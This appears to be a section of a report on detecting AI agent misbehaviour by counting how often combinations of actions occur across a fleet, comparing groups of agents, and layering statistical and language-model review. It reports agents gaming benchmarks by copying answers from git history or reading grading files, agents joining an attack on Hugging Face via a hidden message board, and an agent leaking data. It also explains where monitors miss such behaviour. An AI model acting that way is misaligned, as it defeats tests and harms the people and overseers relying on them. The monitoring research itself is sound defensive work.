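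Behaviour can also recur on a large scale. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the research organisation METR, found that in July 2026 about 700 of some 1,200 agents that shared an unsanctioned message board joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The report doesn't test whether counting combinations of actions would have caught this behaviour.

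Some of the worst harm can happen in a single session. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) mentions an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. A single leak would raise the credentials pair's count from 2 sessions to 3, which would not stand out because the count reaches 3 or more by chance on about one day in three.

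Counting combinations can't protect against a single harmful act, so an operator needs other defences. A reviewer can check every occurrence of a short list of dangerous combinations, but only after the agent has acted. Blocking a combination prevents the harm. Snowflake, a cloud data company, follows a rule from Meta under which the riskiest agents combine untrusted input, private data, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that opens a web page, reads a credentials file and sends data to an outside host combines all three. Where a task doesn't need all three abilities, removing one is safer than waiting for the count to rise.

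Some tasks need all three actions, and nobody can list every dangerous combination in advance. Counting is most useful for behaviour that looks acceptable in any one session and is suspicious only when it appears in many.

### What comparing groups of agents has found

The best evidence that misbehaviour changes the frequency of actions comes from comparing groups of agents, not from following one fleet over time. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, published a tool for such comparisons in April 2026. It works in four steps:

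1. A language model describes each tool call in two short lines, giving the action and its likely purpose without the names of files or software libraries.
2. The program places these descriptions on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together.
3. At each point on the map, it takes the density of one group's actions and subtracts the average density of the other groups' actions.
4. A reviewer reads examples from the areas where one group stands out.

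The groups can be different models on the same tasks or one model on different tasks. The tool doesn't determine whether a difference is harmful.

Zhong and colleagues used it to compare 15 models on Commit0, a benchmark in which an agent must rewrite the code removed from a software project. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, stood out for running commands that search git history, the record of a project's earlier versions. The history still contained the original code, and the agents were copying it. After the benchmark's maintainers fixed this previously unknown flaw, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each.

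In another test, agents were supposed to fix known software bugs, but some looked up the finished fix with the command "git log". The command made up only 79 of 4,006 actions, or 2.0%. Zhong and colleagues showed one of these actions to a language model acting as a judge, which labelled it "a routine investigation step". The judge flagged the problem only after they described the exploit. Programmers routinely read a project's history, so the mistake is understandable. The frequency of the command was a clue that the judge couldn't get from a single action.

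They measured how much reading the tool saves by counting the actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first clear case of misbehaviour. The third test, ImpossibleBench, uses coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating.

| Test | Share of actions that were clear misbehaviour | Actions read, random order | Actions read, Hodoscope's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 6 | 1 |
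| Bug fixing | 3.3% | 29 | 3 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 91 | 4 |

The bug-fixing share is above 2.0% because it includes a related command, "git show". Across the three tests, the tool reduced the amount of reading by a factor of 6 to 23, with the largest reduction where misbehaviour was rarest. However, each count covers only the group already known to misbehave. A reviewer who didn't know which of 15 models to suspect might have to read examples from several, so the reduction in practice could be smaller.

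### When there is no difference to find

A monitor that follows one fleet over time compares the fleet with its own past. If an operator replaced an honest model with one that copied answers from git history, searches of that history would surge on the day of the change. If the fleet had used the copying model from the first day, the rate of these searches would be constant and the monitor would treat it as normal.

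Such behaviour may not be rare. Bühler and colleagues looked at tasks where all three repeated runs passed the tests. In 18% of these cases the agents did things unrelated to the task, and in 7% they read the files used for grading. If agents in a new fleet did the same, this behaviour would be part of the fleet's baseline.

The 2 sessions a day with the credentials pair before the shift were regular, but some of them could also have been leaks. Before accepting that baseline, the operator can have someone read all 60 or so of last month's sessions with the pair. For the many combinations that nobody has time to read, the operator can compare models, agent versions or customer groups with one another, which would reveal a habit that only one model has. As Zhong and colleagues acknowledge, this comparison is less useful when misbehaviour is equally common in every group, and a single run may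 not form a visible cluster.

Slow growth is hard to detect for a similar reason. A baseline that keeps updating on new data can rise along with the behaviour. A frozen baseline helps, but only if the behaviour was absent or rare when the operator froze it.

A failure can also make an action less common. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, had AI agents write programs for games and simulated services, along with checks meant to warn of failures. In Seaquest, a game in which a submarine rescues divers, one program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check never ran and rescues fell to zero without an alarm. An alarm rule based on how often checks failed missed 61% of failures in this game. When the rule also used how often checks succeeded, it missed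 15%.

For a fleet, the equivalent would be agents that stop asking for approval before they delete records. The pair "ask for approval, delete records" becomes rarer, and a monitor that detects only rises misses the change. The operator can make it show up as a rise by defining an action type for the missing step, such as "delete records without approval".

### Most unusual activity is harmless

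Even when a count has really changed, the cause is usually ordinary work. Snowflake tested a detector of dangerous activity on its internal agent sessions and had people review 610 flagged sessions.

| Reviewers' verdict | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 |
| Candidate | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
| Authorised work | 561 |

Only 3.4% of the sessions that Snowflake's detector flagged were confirmed cases, so reviewers read 29 sessions to find each one. Even if every unresolved case turned out to be real, the share would be 8%. The detector analyzes the order of events in a session, not how often they occur, so these figures don't measure how often surge alarms are wrong. Snowflake also says the figures don't represent the detector's accuracy in production.

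The causes of the false alarms also affect counts of action combinations. Most of the flagged sessions were legitimate tasks, such as security reviews and permission checks, that involved the same steps as an attack. To tell these tasks from attacks, reviewers needed the original request, evidence of authorisation and the outcome, none of which a combination count includes.

Cao and colleagues measured how well a monitor distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones. Their general monitor learned the usual ranges of many statistics from 20 normal runs of a program and raised an alarm when a run left those ranges. They compared it with an *outcome rule*, which raises an alarm only when the program has less than half its usual number of successes. They changed the programs' surroundings and counted a program as failing if it lost more than half its performance. The table gives the share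 of cases in which each method raised an alarm for programs written by one AI agent, Codex.

| Task | General monitor, program failed | General monitor, program kept working | Outcome rule, program failed | Outcome rule, program kept working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 95% | 69% | 93% | 11% |
| Kangaroo, another game | 82% | 58% | 91% | 0% |
| Managing a simulated service | 100% | 52% | 92% | 0% |

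The general monitor raised an alarm in at most 3% of runs on these tasks when nothing had changed, so its alarms were strong evidence of a change. They were much weaker evidence of a failure. If one change in ten breaks the program, then with the Seaquest figures, an alarm from the general monitor raises the probability of a failure from 10% to only 13%, while an alarm from the outcome rule raises it to 48%.

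The general monitor tracks statistics for a single program, not combinations across a fleet. Some of the programs that kept working also performed worse than before. On two other tasks, the monitor missed 61% of failures in one and raised alarms on 68% of unchanged days in the other. But surge alarms probably also have difficulty separating harmful from harmless changes, since a count outside its normal range doesn't show what caused it. A fleet operator can get closer to the outcome rule by checking effects, such as whether the outside host received a password.

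Frequent false alarms can be acceptable if investigating them takes few resources. Cao and colleagues replayed 48 ten-day deployments of the simulated service in which the surroundings changed, and used alarms to trigger repairs of the program by an agent. Without repairs, the programs achieved 63% of their normal results. They achieved 74% with their own checks and 89% with the general monitor, although the monitor triggered a repair in 83% of deployments, about twice as often as the checks. The monitor remained the better choice as long as the loss from one repair session was less than 3.7 days of normal results. The calculation would be different for a fleet where people investigate the alarms, because their time costs more and a leaked password can do damage that later repairs can't undo.

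Surge alarms have an advantage over alarms about single sessions because one explanation can cover several sessions. If all six extra sessions involving credentials come from an approved deployment script, a reviewer has to confirm the approval only once. The reviewer should still read all six, because if one is a leak, reading two at random would miss it two times out of three.

### What it costs to find the cause

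Google's Agent Anomaly Detection reduces the work of review with two main layers. A statistical pass over all traffic selects unusual sessions, and a language model then examines only those. A further layer can examine individual tool calls when necessary. The analysis runs separately from the agents, so it doesn't slow them down. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reports that Google first showed the system at its Cloud Next conference in April 2026. The system was still in private preview in September.

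Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes a user who asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time until the agent, by repeatedly calling the same tool, has retrieved the whole catalogue. Nothing in the session breaks a rule, but the number of calls is unusual, so the first layer flags the session. The language model then assigns a 95% probability that someone is systematically copying the catalogue. Whether that is harmful depends on who the user is, since an employee might need the full list for a stock check.

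In this example, the statistical first layer finds an outlier, not a sudden shift. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* says this layer also looks for trends, but doesn't say whether these include changes in how often combinations of actions occur across sessions. A combination monitor could do the same job as this layer by passing the sessions behind each surge to the next layer.

Zhong and colleagues paid about $35 to describe 11,855 actions with a language model. At the same price, describing every action in a fleet with 10,000 sessions a day and 25 actions per session would cost about $740 a day, while describing only the 8 credentials sessions would cost about 60 cents. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used a similar approach for the classifiers that check its models' outputs, running a light check on all traffic and a full analysis only on what the check flagged.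 This cut the extra computation from 23% to about 1%.

A language model in the second layer can also dismiss a real problem, as the judge did with "git log". Telling the model which combination has surged might help, but Zhong and colleagues gave their judge a description of the exploit, which is much more informative than a count. They also added six examples of cheating to judges' instructions. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, this raised the share of cheating runs that GPT-4.1 caught from 36% to 44%, but lowered it from 86% to 58% for GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger judge. Operators should therefore test new examples before adding them.

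Results also vary with the data. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck, the monitor described earlier, on both Llama and Claude Sonnet 5.5. With Sonnet, it flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions in AgentDojo but 31.3% in AgentDrift. An operator who had tested it only on AgentDojo could greatly underestimate how many harmless sessions reviewers would have to check.

Human review is feasible when the automated stages leave few enough cases. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with a language model, not by counting frequencies, and this monitor raised roughly seven moderate alerts a day. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. That is encouraging, but it gives little information about problems that neither the employees nor the monitor noticed.

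Reviewers can also misjudge a correct alarm. On 27 June 2026, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Better detection would not have changed that decision, because the alert had already reached the people who made it.

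A written reason for each dismissal makes such mistakes easier to correct. Snowflake requires a reason for every verdict and keeps it permanently. For a surge, the reason should include a prediction that later counts can test. If a reviewer attributes a rise in the credentials pair to one customer's new deployment script, the extra sessions should all come from that customer and stop when the script stops. If the pair surges for a second customer, the operator should reopen the case.
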